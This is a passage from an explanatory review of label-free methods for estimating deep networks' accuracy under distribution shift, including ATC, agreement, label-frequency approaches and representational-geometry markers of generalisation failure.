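ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. Estimates can correlate highly with true accuracy and still be far from it. For example, a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still rank the models perfectly. The error sizes in the earlier studies are therefore more useful to someone who needs an accuracy estimate for one model.

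The methods did worst on the three datasets that tested models on a single difficult subgroup. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models were overconfident. In the hair-colour data, most blond people are women, so networks learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. Most of the methods the team tried worked well when they split another dataset by category, with no such misleading cue.

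The exact subgroup correlations are less certain than they look. Each comes from 30 networks built from six combinations of design and pretraining, so a strong positive or negative correlation may reflect only a few real differences between networks. The hair-colour test also had just 180 images.

Other methods assume that label frequencies change little, and compare the predicted labels on new data with known frequencies. The assumption fails for a test set that contains only one subgroup, and one such method had a correlation of −0.85 on the chest X-rays. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) used label frequencies from training as a reference and estimated most error rates to within 10 percentage points. Its estimates stayed stable as the predicted labels shifted, but an error of 10 points is large for a detector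 that is meant to fail rarely.

### Signs inside the network

All these estimates need inputs from the new source. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs that a developer could measure beforehand on held-out data. They studied the features that a network passes to its last layer. Each image is a point in the space of these features, and the images of one class form a cloud.

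Their measures come from a formula for how many dimensions the clouds need in order to stay separable. If a random projection reduces the features to *N* dimensions, the smallest *N* at which a flat boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time is

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

*P* is the number of classes, *D* is the effective dimension of the clouds, and *R* is their effective radius. Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the classes are easier to separate. With two classes, *D* = 20, *R* = 1 and Ψ = 0.8, the answer is 25 dimensions.

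By this formula, a lower dimension makes the original classes easier to separate. Yet Chou and colleagues found that networks with lower dimension and utility did worse on new data, even when their held-out accuracy was almost the same. They suggest that such networks are too narrowly specialised to the original classes.

They then examined 20 ImageNet designs, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but when the older weights had higher dimension and utility, the older weights did better on the new data.

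The new data in these experiments contained different classes, and the researchers trained a new last layer to recognise them. The results may not apply to a classifier that keeps its old classes but is used on darker photographs or images from a new camera. The measures can help a developer choose between networks, but they do not predict each network's accuracy.
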